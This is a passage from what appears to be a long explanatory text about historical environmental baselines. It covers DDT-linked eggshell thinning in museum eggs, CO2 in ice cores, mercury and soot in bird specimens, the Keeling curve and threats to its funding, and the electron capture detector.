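The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the survey, has since cut 30% of its workforce. Layoffs in April 2025 hit the divisions that work on lead poisoning, as Wittenberg and Borst (2025) reported in *Trump admin guts CDC’s climate and environment offices*. From January to July 2026 the agency hired 95 people, equal to 16.5% of the staff it had laid off, according to a union analysis in WKJC's *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts*. The union counted about 50 CDC programmes that had money from Congress but few people to do the work. The health department replied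 that the CDC was still meeting its critical responsibilities.

Routine medical tests cannot replace the survey. Public Citizen, a consumer group, describes a study of 1.14 million children's blood tests from one commercial laboratory. Despite its size, the sample does not represent the country, because it includes only children who had a test and whose samples went to that laboratory.

The CDC also needs representative data to decide which children have unusually high exposure. Since 2021 its reference value for blood lead has been 3.5 µg/dL, the level that 97.5% of American children aged one to five did not exceed. This value is based on how children compare with one another, not on what level is safe. If every child's blood lead doubled, a reference value recalculated the same way would double too.

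## Recovering baselines from museum specimens and trapped air

A reference value that rises with everyone's exposure cannot reveal a harm that everyone shares. Human memory has a similar weakness, which the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described in 1995 as shifting baselines. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks they saw at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. By the time the next generation began, stocks were lower, and that level became the new normal.

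Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 2% a year. After three scientists have worked consecutive 30-year careers, 84% of the fish will be gone, but each scientist will have seen a decline of only 45%. Laws can also set the baseline too late. The Solutions Journal describes laws that require fish populations to recover to their level of, say, 20 years earlier, even when they were already depleted by then.

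Investigators need physical material from an earlier time to find out what the level was then. Patterson looked for natural lead in polar ice and old skeletons. Birds' eggs, feathers and bubbles of old air have provided baselines for other harms.

### Broken eggs in falcons' nests

In the 1950s, British naturalists began to find many more broken eggs in the nests of peregrine falcons. *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey* (Ratcliffe, 1967) reported broken eggs in 3 of 109 nest sites (3%) examined between 1904 and 1950, and in 47 of 168 (28%) examined between 1951 and 1966. The parents seemed to have destroyed most of the eggs themselves, and observers had seen peregrines eating them.

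Collectors had been emptying eggs and keeping the shells since the nineteenth century. The weight of an eggshell does not depend on how closely anyone watched the nest, so shells from before and after 1950 can be compared even if people began watching nests more closely then.

Derek Ratcliffe needed to estimate the thickness of these shells without breaking them. He weighed each shell, measured its length and breadth, and calculated an index, as Birds Outside My Window's *How Museums Saved The Peregrine Falcon* (2017) explains:

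index = weight of shell (mg) / [length (mm) × breadth (mm)]

The weight of a shell is its surface area times its thickness times its density. In eggs of similar shape, the surface area is proportional to length times breadth. Dividing the weight by length times breadth therefore gives a number proportional to thickness, as long as the density stays the same.

The index for British peregrines averaged a steady 1.82 for more than 125 years. After 1947 it averaged 1.53, a fall of 16%. At the lower average, the shell of an egg 50 mm long and 40 mm wide would weigh 3.06 grams instead of 3.64, a difference that someone holding a single egg could easily miss.

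Slow decay in museum drawers cannot explain the fall in shell weight, because it would have made the oldest shells the lightest. A change in how eggs were collected is a more serious possibility. If early collectors took fresh eggs and later ones took eggs that had failed to hatch, the later shells could be thinner for that reason alone. But such a change should have affected other species too, and many of them showed no thinning.

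Ratcliffe compared these species in a longer paper, *Changes attributable to pesticides in egg breakage frequency and eggshell thickness*. By then he put the fall in relative shell weight at 19.1% for peregrines, 17.2% for sparrowhawks and 9.9% for golden eagles. Six other species lost between 4.8% (carrion crows) and 12.7% (merlins), while eight, including buzzards, ravens and guillemots, had no significant change. In peregrines and sparrowhawks, thinning began in 1946–47, but their populations did not crash until after 1955. Ratcliffe thought that unusually heavy adult deaths had played a large part in the crash, and that the broken eggs may have contributed and would certainly have slowed any recovery.

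### How researchers tied the thinning to DDT

The insecticide DDT came into general use in Britain between 1946 and 1948, just as the shells became thinner. Another insecticide, gamma-BHC, came into general use in the same years, so the timing could not show which was responsible. Industrial chemicals called PCBs were also accumulating in wildlife.

American collections showed the same change. Hickey and Anderson (1968), in *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds*, found that the eggshells of three declining American species had thinned by 19% or more from 1947 onwards. They used about 1,700 eggs from 39 museums, according to Eos' *Sooty bird bellies yield insights into historical air pollution*.

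Hickey and Anderson also looked for eggs that should not have changed if DDT was the cause. The Field Museum's *Eggshells, DDT, Collections, and Study Design* describes two such comparisons. Peregrines on the Queen Charlotte Islands, off western Canada, lived where researchers expected little effect from DDT, and their shells had not thinned significantly. The shells of red-tailed hawks, golden eagles and great horned owls in California had not thinned significantly either. These birds ate mainly land mammals, so they took in less DDT than birds that ate fish or other birds. The Chicago museum had long told visitors that its peregrine eggs helped to demonstrate the thinning. A staff member who reread the paper found that those eggs had come from the Canadian islands and belonged to the comparison group.

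A dose-response pattern provided further evidence. DDT breaks down into DDE, a compound that persists in animals' fat, and by the 1960s chemists had a detector sensitive enough to measure such residues. Cade, Lincer and colleagues (1971), in *DDE Residues and Eggshell Changes in Alaskan Falcons and Hawks*, compared five groups of birds:

| Birds in Alaska | DDE in eggs (ppm of fat) | Loss of shell thickness |
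|---|---|---|
| Tundra peregrines | 889 | 21.7% |
| Taiga (northern forest) peregrines | 673 | 16.8% |
| Aleutian peregrines | 167 | 7.5% |
| Rough-legged hawks | 22.5 | 3.3% |
| Gyrfalcons | 3.88 | none |

The species might differ in sensitivity, but the pattern also held among the three groups of peregrines. Even so, birds with more DDE could also have had more of some other pollutant.

Feeding experiments could settle this because the researchers chose what the birds ate. Heath, Spann and Kreitzer (1969), in *Marked DDE Impairment of Mallard Reproduction in Controlled Studies*, gave captive mallards feed containing 10 or 40 ppm of DDE. The ducks laid eggs with thinner shells, more of which cracked, and many more embryos died. DDT itself did less damage than DDE.

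Results from ducks might not apply to falcons, but captive American kestrels, which are small falcons, were also tested. Porter and Wiemeyer (1969), in *Dieldrin and DDT*, fed them both insecticides. The kestrels laid eggs with thinner shells and destroyed more of their eggs, as wild birds of prey were doing. This experiment could not separate the effects of the two chemicals, but a later one used DDE alone. In *DDE-induced eggshell-thinning in the American kestrel*, captive kestrels that ate more DDE laid eggs with thinner shells. The relationship between DDE in the egg and shell thinning was the same in wild kestrels near Ithaca, New York, whose shells were on average 10% thinner than shells from before DDT. This match is the most direct evidence that DDE caused the thinning in the wild, because any other pollutant with a large effect should have made the wild birds' shells thinner than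 their DDE levels predicted.

The thinning was slow to disappear. Longcore and Stendell (1977), in *Shell thinning and reproductive impairment in black ducks*, found that hens fed DDE for two breeding seasons laid eggs with shells about 20% thinner than those of other hens. After two years on clean feed, the DDE in their eggs had fallen by about 90%, but the shells were still about 10% thinner. About half the thinning may have remained because small amounts of DDE do more damage per unit than large ones, as with lead, or because the earlier exposure permanently harmed the hens.

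Thin shells did not always lead to a population collapse. *Eggshell thinning and organochlorine residues in eggs and prey of Peregrine Falcons* (1980) reports that the shell index in the Australian state of Victoria was 20.4% lower than before 1952. Eggs were breaking there too, but peregrines were still common for a bird of prey and had moderate breeding success.

Some species had no stable baseline before DDT. *Birds' eggs started to thin long before DDT* (Milius, 1998) reports that Rhys Green measured several thousand thrush eggs from three museums and found that British thrushes' shells had been thinning since the nineteenth century. Since 1850 the index had fallen by 7 to 10% in blackbirds, 6% in song thrushes, 4% in mistle thrushes and 2% in ring ouzels. Green suspected that acid pollution from burning coal had reduced the calcium available to the birds. If researchers had compared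 thrush eggs from 1850 with eggs from 1970, they could have blamed DDT for a decline that began long before it. The peregrine record is less open to this mistake because the index was steady for over a century and then dropped within a few years.

### Carbon dioxide in Antarctic ice

Continuous, precise measurements of carbon dioxide in the air began in 1958, when the level was 315 ppm. Neftel, Moor and Oeschger, in *Evidence from polar ice cores*, noted that estimates of the pre-industrial level ranged from 250 to 290 ppm. The rise by 1958 could therefore have been anywhere from 25 to 65 ppm.

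Bubbles in polar ice contain samples of old air. Snow that falls on an ice sheet slowly packs into firn, a porous layer through which air can still move. Somewhere between 40 and 120 metres down, the pores close and trap the air.

Because the pores close so late, the air is younger than the ice around it. *Historical CO2 Record from the Siple Station Ice Core* (Neftel, Friedli and colleagues, 1994) reports that ice from 1663 contains air from about 1734 to 1756, with 279 ppm of carbon dioxide, and ice from 1891 contains air from about 1962 to 1983, with 328 ppm. Giving the air the same date as the ice would place the whole rise about 80 years too early. At Law Dome, another Antarctic site, researchers sampled air at several depths, from the surface down to where the bubbles close, to work out the age difference.

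In *Revised records of atmospheric trace gases CO2, CH4, N2O, and δ13C-CO2*, Rubino, Etheridge and colleagues (2019) describe how they extract air from ice cores. They saw off the outside of the core, put about a kilogram of ice into a steel container with a perforated cylinder inside, like a cheese grater, and pump the air out of the container. They then shake it for ten minutes, which grates the ice and releases about 70 millilitres of old air. To measure any contamination, as blanks do in lead analysis, they put air of known composition through the same procedure with bubble-free ice they have grown.

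The best check on ice core CO2 records is to compare them with direct measurements from the same years. This is possible at Law Dome, where heavy snowfall has already sealed recent air in the ice. The record in *Natural and anthropogenic changes in atmospheric CO2 over the last 1000 years* (Etheridge, Steele and colleagues, 1996) overlaps with direct measurements by up to 20 years, and *Ice core records of atmospheric carbon dioxide* (Bauska, 2024) calls the agreement excellent. Preindustrial CO2 in the Law Dome record varied between 275 and 284 ppm, so the usual figure of 280 ppm is an approximation.

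Three Antarctic ice cores give average carbon dioxide levels of 280.3, 281.8 and 283.0 ppm for the years 800 to 1800. Carbon dioxide mixes too well over Antarctica for the air itself to have differed that much. Bauska suspects that small changes within the ice caused the differences, and concludes that nobody can yet determine the absolute level to within 3 ppm. This uncertainty is small compared with the modern rise of about 140 ppm.

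Other problems with ice records matter much more. Greenland ice contains carbonate dust that can react with acids and add carbon dioxide to the bubbles, so it has no reliable record of carbon dioxide, although it preserved one of lead. Meltwater absorbs the gas from the air and can raise nearby readings after it refreezes, but researchers can usually see the melted layers and avoid them. Short-lived changes are harder to recover because air mixes in the firn and bubbles close gradually. Even where a lot of snow falls, the ice shows no changes shorter than about a decade. A sharp fall in carbon dioxide around 1600 measures more than 10 ppm at Law Dome but is largely absent from a core drilled where snow accumulates slowly.

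The trapped air also provides evidence of where the extra carbon dioxide came from. As carbon dioxide rose, a smaller share of its carbon was carbon-13, the heavier stable isotope. Plants take up proportionally less carbon-13, so burning fossil fuels, which come from ancient organic matter, lowers its share in the air. Gas from volcanoes or a warming ocean would not have lowered it.

### Mercury in albatross feathers

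Birds get rid of some mercury by storing it in growing feathers, so old feathers can show how much mercury the birds took in. But curators also preserved specimens with mercury compounds, which added mercury to the oldest feathers. This would make the baseline look too high and could hide a real increase.

Anh-Thu Vo and colleagues at Harvard dealt with this problem in a study of Pacific black-footed albatrosses, summarised in ACAP's *Organic mercury levels have increased over time in Black-footed Albatross feathers* (2011). They measured methylmercury, the form that builds up in animals, separately from the inorganic mercury that curators had presumably applied. Older specimens of two other species, which had not been exposed to mercury at sea, also had more inorganic mercury than newer ones, which supported the idea that it came from the museums.

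Across the 120 years of specimens, feathers from after 1940 and after 1990 had significantly higher methylmercury levels than earlier ones. The increase remained after Vo and colleagues adjusted for changes in diet, which they estimated from nitrogen and carbon isotopes in the feathers. The adjustment was needed because a bird that starts eating larger predators takes in more mercury even if the sea is no more polluted.

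However, the specimens from 1880 to 1949 came from Harvard and the more recent ones from the University of Washington, according to Harvard Gazette's *Old specimens, fresh answers* (2011), so any difference between the two collections could look like a change over time. Measuring methylmercury rules out the most obvious such difference, the preservative, but there may be others. Vo also cautioned that nobody knew whether these levels harmed this species, although similar levels were associated with harm in other waterbirds.

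Other feathers suggest increases of very different sizes. *Global mercury concentrations in biota* reports that mercury doubled in Alaskan yellow-billed loons between 1845 and 2012 and rose at least tenfold in North American rusty blackbirds between 1871 and 2015. *Mercury Concentrations in Feathers of Albatrosses and Large Petrels at South Georgia* found some evidence of a slight rise since before 1950 in wandering albatrosses from that far South Atlantic island, but mercury varied so much from year to year that the few older measurements could not establish a clear trend.

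### Soot on museum birds

Shane DuBay and Carl Fuldner, graduate students in biology and art history at the University of Chicago, used the soot on birds' feathers to track past air pollution. For *Bird specimens track 135 years of atmospheric black carbon and environmental policy* (2017), they photographed more than 1,300 birds collected between 1880 and 2015 in the industrial north-east and Midwest of the United States. They chose five species with naturally pale bellies and used calibrated lighting, so that a darker belly in the photograph meant more soot on the bird.

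These birds grow new feathers every year, so the soot on each one dates from about the year of its death. The date on the specimen's label therefore dates the soot more precisely than ice usually dates the air trapped in it. The birds were equally dirty all over, including on the side that lay against the drawer, which suggests that the dirt didn't come from the museums themselves, though they stood in sooty cities. DuBay and Fuldner also left out the few birds that, according to museum records, someone had tried to wash. Electron microscope images confirmed that the dirt contained black carbon, as McShea explains in an article for the Carnegie Museum of Natural History.

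The birds were dirtiest in the first decade of the twentieth century. The soot on them then rose and fell with coal consumption, dropping during the Depression, until about the middle of the century. After that the birds became much cleaner even though coal consumption kept rising, because people were burning coal more efficiently and switching to other fuels in places where coal had been dirtiest. Coal sales would therefore have been a poor measure of how much soot was in the air after mid-century.

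The birds show whether the air was dirtier or cleaner than in other years, but not how much soot it contained. DuBay and Fuldner still argued that existing estimates of soot emissions before 1910 were too low. Shuka Schwarz, a physicist who studies soot, questioned this because the birds came from industrial areas while the estimates covered the whole country. Fuldner replied that most of the country's soot had come from the kind of coal mined in the region where the birds were from. His reply makes the comparison more reasonable, but birds from other regions would provide a better test.

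### Material kept for other reasons

The people who collected these eggs and birds were not studying pollution, so a collector in 1900 could not have chosen thick-shelled eggs to make DDT look harmful. Nor could the collector have planned to leave later researchers enough eggs from every region. The specimens were still useful because the collectors recorded when and where they found them. Without the dates, Ratcliffe could have shown that some shells were thinner than others but not that the thinning began in the late 1940s.

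The museums had also kept the objects themselves, so later researchers could ask new questions. Green measured shell thickness directly in two thrush species by passing a thin probe through the hole the collector had made to empty the egg. Vo could separate two forms of mercury because the feathers still existed. If a curator in 1950 had recorded only their total mercury and thrown the feathers away, nobody could now tell how much had come from the sea and how much from the museum.

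## Carbon dioxide: the Keeling curve and its funding

Air trapped in Antarctic ice shows how much carbon dioxide the atmosphere held before industry, but it blurs changes shorter than about a decade. Detecting the rise from one year to the next required very precise measurements of fresh air, because in the late 1950s the level rose by only about 0.7 ppm a year from 315 ppm, or roughly 0.2%.

In 1958 the American chemist Charles David Keeling began a record on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa that was precise enough to show carbon dioxide building up in the air. The record, now called the Keeling curve, measures the cause of a diffuse harm, and it began long before most of that harm occurred. Keeling's son Ralph, who now runs the programme, says in *Donald Trump's war on climate science has staggering implications* (2025) that the resulting warming was evident by the early 1990s.

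### Why earlier readings scattered

Scientists had suspected since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide from burning fuel might build up and warm the air, but had no solid evidence that carbon dioxide levels were rising. Keeling recalled in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2* that published readings ranged from under 200 ppm near the North Pole to over 350 ppm in continental air and near the equator.

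Some of this scatter reflected real differences in the air. Plants and soil give off carbon dioxide at night, when it collects near the ground, leaves take it up by day, and chimneys add more. But much of the scatter came from the chemical method used to measure the gas. A Scandinavian network absorbed carbon dioxide in a solution of barium hydroxide, and its readings varied greatly even though the samplers chose open places away from local sources.

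Most planners of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research effort in 1957 and 1958, thought the scatter made better instruments unnecessary. They reasoned that carbon dioxide varied so much from place to place that ordinary chemical methods were accurate enough. This was circular, because errors in those methods had helped produce the scatter.

The older data also wrongly suggested that nearly all the carbon dioxide from burning fuel was staying in the air, whereas Roger Revelle, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, and the chemist Hans Suess had predicted that the oceans would absorb much of it.

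Keeling began measuring in 1955 with a manometer, which uses a column of mercury to measure the pressure of a gas. In a five-litre flask of air at normal pressure (760 millimetres of mercury), carbon dioxide at 315 ppm would contribute only 0.24 millimetres, too little to read accurately. Keeling froze the carbon dioxide with liquid nitrogen, pumped away the other gases, and let it warm up in a much smaller space. In a five-millilitre chamber, the carbon dioxide from that flask would exert a pressure of about 240 millimetres, so an error of a tenth of a millimetre would change the result by only 0.13 ppm.

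With this method, Keeling kept finding about 315 ppm around midday, even among dense plants, because turbulence mixed the local air with the air above. In June 1955 the lowest value in a Yosemite forest was 316.2 ppm, and he found 315.9 ppm over barren ground a few miles away. At 3,500 metres in California's White Mountains, the level barely changed over five days.

### The infrared analyser and its reference gases

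The manometer took over an hour per sample, so Keeling proposed a faster instrument for continuous measurements. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light at certain wavelengths, while nitrogen and oxygen do not. Infrared analysers of the time usually sent light through two tubes, one containing the air sample and the other a gas that absorbed none of the light. The light then warmed a sealed chamber of carbon dioxide beyond each tube.

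The more carbon dioxide the sample contained, the less light reached the chamber behind it. That chamber stayed cooler, so its pressure was lower, and a thin membrane between the two chambers bent towards it. The instrument turned this movement into an electrical signal. Water vapour also absorbs infrared light, so the operator had to dry the air first.

The signal drifts as the lamp ages or the temperature changes. To correct for this, the operator regularly runs reference gases with known amounts of carbon dioxide through the same instrument. Suppose gases with 310 and 320 ppm give readings of 50 and 70 on the chart, and outside air gives 60. The air is halfway between them, so it contains 315 ppm. If drift later adds 4 to every reading, the air will give 64 and the reference gases 54 and 74, so the result will still be 315 ppm.

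This works only if the carbon dioxide concentration of the reference gases is known, and in 1956 no suitable gases existed. Keeling used the manometer, which was slow but accurate, to measure that concentration. He could then use the gases to calibrate the faster analyser, and could replace an analyser without starting a new record.

*The Enduring Climate Legacy of Mauna Loa*, published in Air & Space Magazine about sixty years later, describes the routine. Technicians calibrated the instrument for 15 minutes before and after each hourly sample, and for a full hour every 25th hour. The long calibration therefore came an hour later each time, so the gap it left in the data did not always fall at the same time of day.

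The early scale had an error because the first reference gases contained carbon dioxide in nitrogen, and carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light slightly differently in nitrogen than in air. Keeling and his co-workers later corrected the data, which raised the early figures by a few ppm but had much less effect on the trend.

### Choosing the air

Harry Wexler, research director of the US Weather Bureau, had a hut near the top of Mauna Loa and plans for a larger observatory. Keeling met him in Washington in early 1956, and within 15 minutes Wexler decided to support continuous carbon dioxide measurements on Mauna Loa. Keeling had not yet tested the type of analyser needed, and its manufacturer did not claim that it was accurate enough for the work.

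The observatory stands on bare lava about 3,400 metres up, in the middle of the Pacific. Winds bring it well-mixed air from a large part of the northern hemisphere. But local air reaches it too. On sunny days, air rises from the vegetation on the lower slopes, and at night, air flowing down the mountain can carry carbon dioxide from volcanic vents.

The scientists therefore discard hours when local air seems to have reached the instruments. The monthly averages use only hours with "background" conditions, according to *Trends in CO2* from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which now runs the observatory. A computer program marks readings that fluctuate too much or are higher than expected, and a person then checks them.

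Discarding readings because they look too high could bias a record. The best check is to measure somewhere with different local conditions. Air collected in flasks at the South Pole, where there are no forests or volcanic vents nearby, also showed carbon dioxide rising.

Keeling even obtained a useful record from a pier at La Jolla, near San Diego, where city air contaminated most of the readings. City air almost always adds carbon dioxide, so he kept only the lowest value each week. These weekly minimums varied much less than the daily minimums, and their monthly averages followed a consistent pattern.

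### The first years at Mauna Loa

On its first day, in March 1958, the analyser measured 313 ppm, by luck within 1 ppm of what Keeling had told the operator to expect. The corrected record now gives about 316 ppm for that month. The level rose in April and again in May, and then power failures stopped the equipment for several weeks. By July the level had fallen below the March value, and Keeling feared that the readings would be hopelessly erratic.

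The changes in carbon dioxide turned out to follow the seasons. The concentration peaked in May, just before northern forests came into leaf, fell as plants grew over the summer, and rose again in winter as plant matter decayed. The difference between the highest and lowest months was about 6 ppm, several times the yearly rise. But the cycle repeated almost exactly in the second year, so Keeling could compare each month with the same month a year earlier and see that the whole curve had moved up.

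Revelle and others had hoped only for a reliable baseline to compare with measurements 10 or 20 years later. After two years, Keeling had a rough estimate of the yearly rise. The detection formula of Weatherhead and colleagues implies that a rise of 0.7 ppm a year would take about 13 years to detect with monthly noise of 10 ppm, and just over one year with noise of 0.3 ppm, if each month's noise is independent.

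The frequency of the measurements mattered as well as their precision. Revelle had favoured large surveys of the air and ocean, perhaps one every decade. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* notes that with so few measurements, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether later readings were comparable with earlier ones, or whether the rise was a random fluctuation. In Mongabay's *Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve* (2008), Ralph Keeling estimates that convincing evidence would have taken decades if scientists had measured carbon dioxide as rarely as they surveyed the Atlantic's deep circulation.

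### Tracing the rise to fossil fuel

By early 1962 Keeling could tell that about half the carbon dioxide from fossil fuel was staying in the air. Something was therefore absorbing a large share of the gas, which settled the earlier disagreement in favour of Revelle and Suess.

The accounts still give about the same answer. One ppm of carbon dioxide in the whole atmosphere contains about 2.13 billion tonnes of carbon. According to a NOAA report that a climate blog reprinted, Desdemona Despair's *Another record high for NOAA Annual Greenhouse Gas Index in 2025* (2026), the global average rose by 2.5 ppm a year from 2016 to 2025. Energy statistics put fossil fuel emissions at about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year in that decade, and clearing forests and other land added roughly 1 billion more. In round figures:

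| Average per year, 2016–2025 | Billion tonnes of carbon | Equivalent in ppm |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from fossil fuel | 10 | 4.7 |
| Emissions from clearing land | 1 | 0.5 |
| Increase in the air | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Left for oceans and plants to absorb | 5.7 | 2.7 |

People emitted about twice as much carbon as the air gained, so oceans and land plants together must have removed more carbon from the air than they added, and cannot have caused the rise. Errors in the energy statistics could not easily reverse this conclusion, because actual emissions would have to be less than half the reported amount.

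Scripps adds that the curve fits well if 57% of all fossil fuel emissions have stayed in the air. Scripps chose that percentage to match the two ends of the record, so the match there proves nothing. The same percentage also reproduces the curve's shape between the ends, including the steeper rise in later years, and this is better evidence.

Carbon isotopes provide a separate test of where the added carbon dioxide came from. The falling share of carbon-13 points to plant matter, old or recent, and counts against volcanoes and the ocean. Carbon-14 distinguishes old plant matter from recent. Cosmic rays keep making this radioactive isotope in the upper air, and living plants take it up. Half of it decays about every 5,700 years, so coal and oil, which are millions of years old, have none left. Suess found in the 1950s that recent wood contained slightly less carbon-14 than wood from the nineteenth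 century, as one would expect if carbon from fossil fuel had diluted it. Nuclear weapons tests soon added much more carbon-14 to the air, so the clearest evidence comes from wood that grew before them.

Burning uses oxygen, while a warming ocean or a volcano can release carbon dioxide without using any. Oxygen in the air has been falling by about 4 to 5 ppm a year, which is hard to measure because air contains about 209,500 ppm of it. In the late 1980s Ralph Keeling developed an instrument precise enough to track the change.

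The size of the fall in oxygen also helps show where the absorbed carbon went. Burning fossil fuels uses about 1.4 molecules of oxygen for each molecule of carbon dioxide it produces, so adding 4.7 ppm of carbon dioxide should remove about 6.6 ppm of oxygen. The measured fall is smaller, mainly because growing plants release oxygen. Seawater does not release oxygen when it absorbs carbon dioxide, so researchers can use the difference between the expected and measured falls to estimate how much carbon plants and the ocean have each absorbed.

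### "Routine monitoring"

In 1963 Congress cut the budget of the Weather Bureau, which then ran the observatory. The measurements stopped early in 1964, and the record has no monthly averages for February to April. Keeling restarted them with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. The gap did little harm to the record because it was short, the seasonal cycle was regular, and the reference gases made the readings before and after it comparable.

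Keeling concluded from this in his 1998 autobiography that long environmental records have "no particular priority in the funding world", even when their main value is their continuity (recounted in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Maunaloa research station, vital to global CO2 data, could close*).

In the 1970s and 1980s, officials at NSF and NOAA also regarded Keeling's work as routine monitoring rather than research, and tried to hand all carbon dioxide measurements to NOAA. Their argument was reasonable, because NSF exists to fund new discoveries, and a measurement that has to continue for decades seems better suited to an agency with a permanent staff and a regular budget.

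Scripps, which is defending its own programme, replies that its scientists improved the methods and made discoveries because they knew the data so well. In the mid-1990s, for example, Keeling and his colleagues used the long records to show that the growing season in the northern hemisphere had lengthened. But funders at one point required the programme to produce two discoveries a year. Such a change takes decades to show, so no scientist could have promised to find it in a particular year.

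According to Scripps, favourable scientific reviews were easier to get than steady funding. The most serious threat to the Scripps programme came in the early 1980s, when three agencies cooperated to put all the measurements under NOAA. The Department of Energy eventually rescued the programme.

### Two programmes on one mountain

NOAA had begun its own measurements at Mauna Loa in May 1974, and they have run in parallel with the Keeling programme since. Pieter Tans, who led NOAA's carbon dioxide group, told Air & Space Magazine that on a graph the difference between the two records was less than the thickness of the line. He also regarded the Keeling programme as insurance in case a future president or Congress decided climate change was a hoax and cut NOAA's work.

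Having two programmes is incomplete insurance, because both draw air from the same tower and depend on the observatory that NOAA runs. Their agreement is a good check on the instruments and calibration, but both can lose access to the site at once. This happened in late November 2022, when Mauna Loa erupted and lava cut the observatory's road and power line. NOAA used measurements from Maunakea, a volcano about 21 miles to the north, from December until early July 2023, when its Mauna Loa series resumed.

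### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

In spring 2025 the government's cost-cutting body, the Department of Government Efficiency, considered closing the Hilo office from which staff run the observatory. The lease cost $164,391 a year, according to DW's *Climate observatory with edge over satellites faces DOGE ax* (2025). On 30 June the Trump administration published a 2026 budget proposal that, according to Eos (2025), would have given NOAA nothing for climate research, abolished the agency's research office and ended funding for Mauna Loa.

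Congress instead kept the research office and its funding for 2026, though it moved some of the office's programmes to the National Weather Service. The administration again proposed abolishing the office for 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026) explains that the House committee's bill would keep the office with 2% less money than in 2026, and that the accompanying report would direct NOAA not to close its laboratories. By 28 July 2026 nobody had introduced a Senate bill.

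Work can stop even when Congress has approved the money. In April 2026 a pause in federal grants forced NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory, which measures carbon dioxide, to put staff on leave. They returned after the government released the funds on 16 April, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school.

The observatory was still reporting that summer. Carbon dioxide averaged about 431 ppm in April, a record at the time, according to Scientific American's *Carbon dioxide levels in the atmosphere just hit a ‘depressing’ new record* (2026). NOAA's average for July was 429.12 ppm, up from 427.87 a year earlier. The drop from April to July is seasonal.

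Ralph Keeling has not named a replacement for the site. He told Hawaiʻi Public Radio in 2025 that it was unclear who could step in if NOAA's money disappeared. His father could turn to NSF in 1963, but this time NSF and NASA faced cuts as well. Keeling has set up a foundation to raise support for long-term measurements, and said he was determined to keep the record going somehow.

### Whether satellites and other stations are enough

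The world could arguably manage without measurements from Mauna Loa. NOAA calculates the global average, 425.62 ppm in 2025, from sites around the world, and other countries run their own stations. Satellites cover places that no station can. Caltech's *Atmospheric carbon dioxide is rising at almost twice the past decade's average* (2026) describes how scientists are using them to track the faster rise in near real time during the current El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The temporary move to Maunakea also shows that a nearby site can fill a gap.

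These sources are enough to show whether carbon dioxide is still rising, but they are less adequate for detecting small changes in the rate. If the world cut fossil fuel emissions by 5%, the yearly rise would at first slow by only about 0.2 ppm, and an uncorrected instrument drift of 0.1 ppm a year could hide half of that. Natural variability would make the slowdown even harder to see. The global level rose by 2.06 ppm in 2025, and the Met Office's *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2027* predicts that El Niño will push the increase towards record levels.

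Measuring carbon dioxide this precisely is especially hard from a satellite. Satellites measure how much sunlight the gas absorbs as the light passes through the atmosphere, so they give an average for the whole column of air instead of the level at one place. Noel Cressie, a statistician who works on NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2, told DW that clouds and airborne particles interfere with the measurements, and that the readings need a lot of calibration. NASA launched the satellite in 2014, 56 years after the Mauna Loa record began.

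Other ground stations are a better substitute, but several of the most important ones depend on the same budget. The 2026 proposal would have closed three more American greenhouse gas observatories along with Mauna Loa, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump's Budget Would End 7 Decades of Mauna Loa Greenhouse Gas Measurements*. NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory also maintains the reference gases that stations in other countries use to calibrate their instruments. If the laboratory closed without handing over that work, those stations could continue measuring, but it would gradually become harder to tell whether a small difference between two stations' readings came from the air or from their reference gases.

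## CFCs: Lovelock's electron capture detector

In 1971 the air held about 325 ppm of carbon dioxide and about 50 parts per trillion (ppt) of CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used in spray cans and insulating foam. CFC-11 was more than six million times rarer than carbon dioxide, far too rare for the infrared analyser on Mauna Loa to detect. The English chemist James Lovelock could measure it because he had invented the electron capture detector in the 1950s, at first more or less by accident.

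### How the detector works

The detector sits at the end of a gas chromatograph, a long narrow tube through which a carrier gas, usually nitrogen, pushes the sample. Different substances travel at different speeds, so they leave the tube one after another. Each then passes through the detector, a small chamber containing two electrodes and a weak radioactive source.

The source gives off fast electrons, which knock other electrons loose from molecules of the carrier gas. A voltage draws the loose electrons to the positive electrode, so a small, steady current flows. Nitrogen does not hold on to electrons, but a molecule rich in chlorine or fluorine readily captures one. The resulting negative ion is tens of thousands of times heavier than an electron and moves much more slowly. It usually meets a positive ion and loses its charge before reaching the electrode. The current therefore drops,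 and the size of the drop shows how much of the substance is in the chamber.

Most substances in air or living tissue capture few electrons, so they do not mask a trace of a chlorinated compound. Oxygen captures some, but it leaves the tube at a different time. The entry *electron capture detector* in IUPAC's glossary of chemical terms gives a detection limit as low as one part per trillion for some substances. The detector responds differently to each compound, so the chemist has to calibrate it with a known amount of each.

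*The Saga of the Electron-Capture Detector* (Ettre and Morris, 2007) traces the invention to British research on the common cold. Around 1948 Lovelock needed to measure draughts too faint for existing instruments, and built one using radium scraped from the dials of a wartime aircraft. It also responded to cigarette smoke and to tiny amounts of halocarbons, the family of compounds that includes CFCs, but nobody was interested. A few years later he was testing another detector at low voltage when impurities in supposedly pure substances produced dozens of large peaks. The solvent carbon tetrachloride then put the device out of action for weeks because some had soaked into a rubber seal. Lovelock shelved the detector and did not publish a working design until 1960.

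The detector's first important use was to find pesticide residues. DDT and many other insecticides of the time contained several chlorine atoms per molecule, and their residues in food and wildlife were often too small for older methods to detect. Scientists from Shell and the US Food and Drug Administration presented the first such measurements in 1961. By 1962 a manufacturer was advertising the signal from one picogram (a trillionth of a gram) of pesticide. About four millilitres of air with 50 ppt of CFC-11 contain the same mass of CFC-11.

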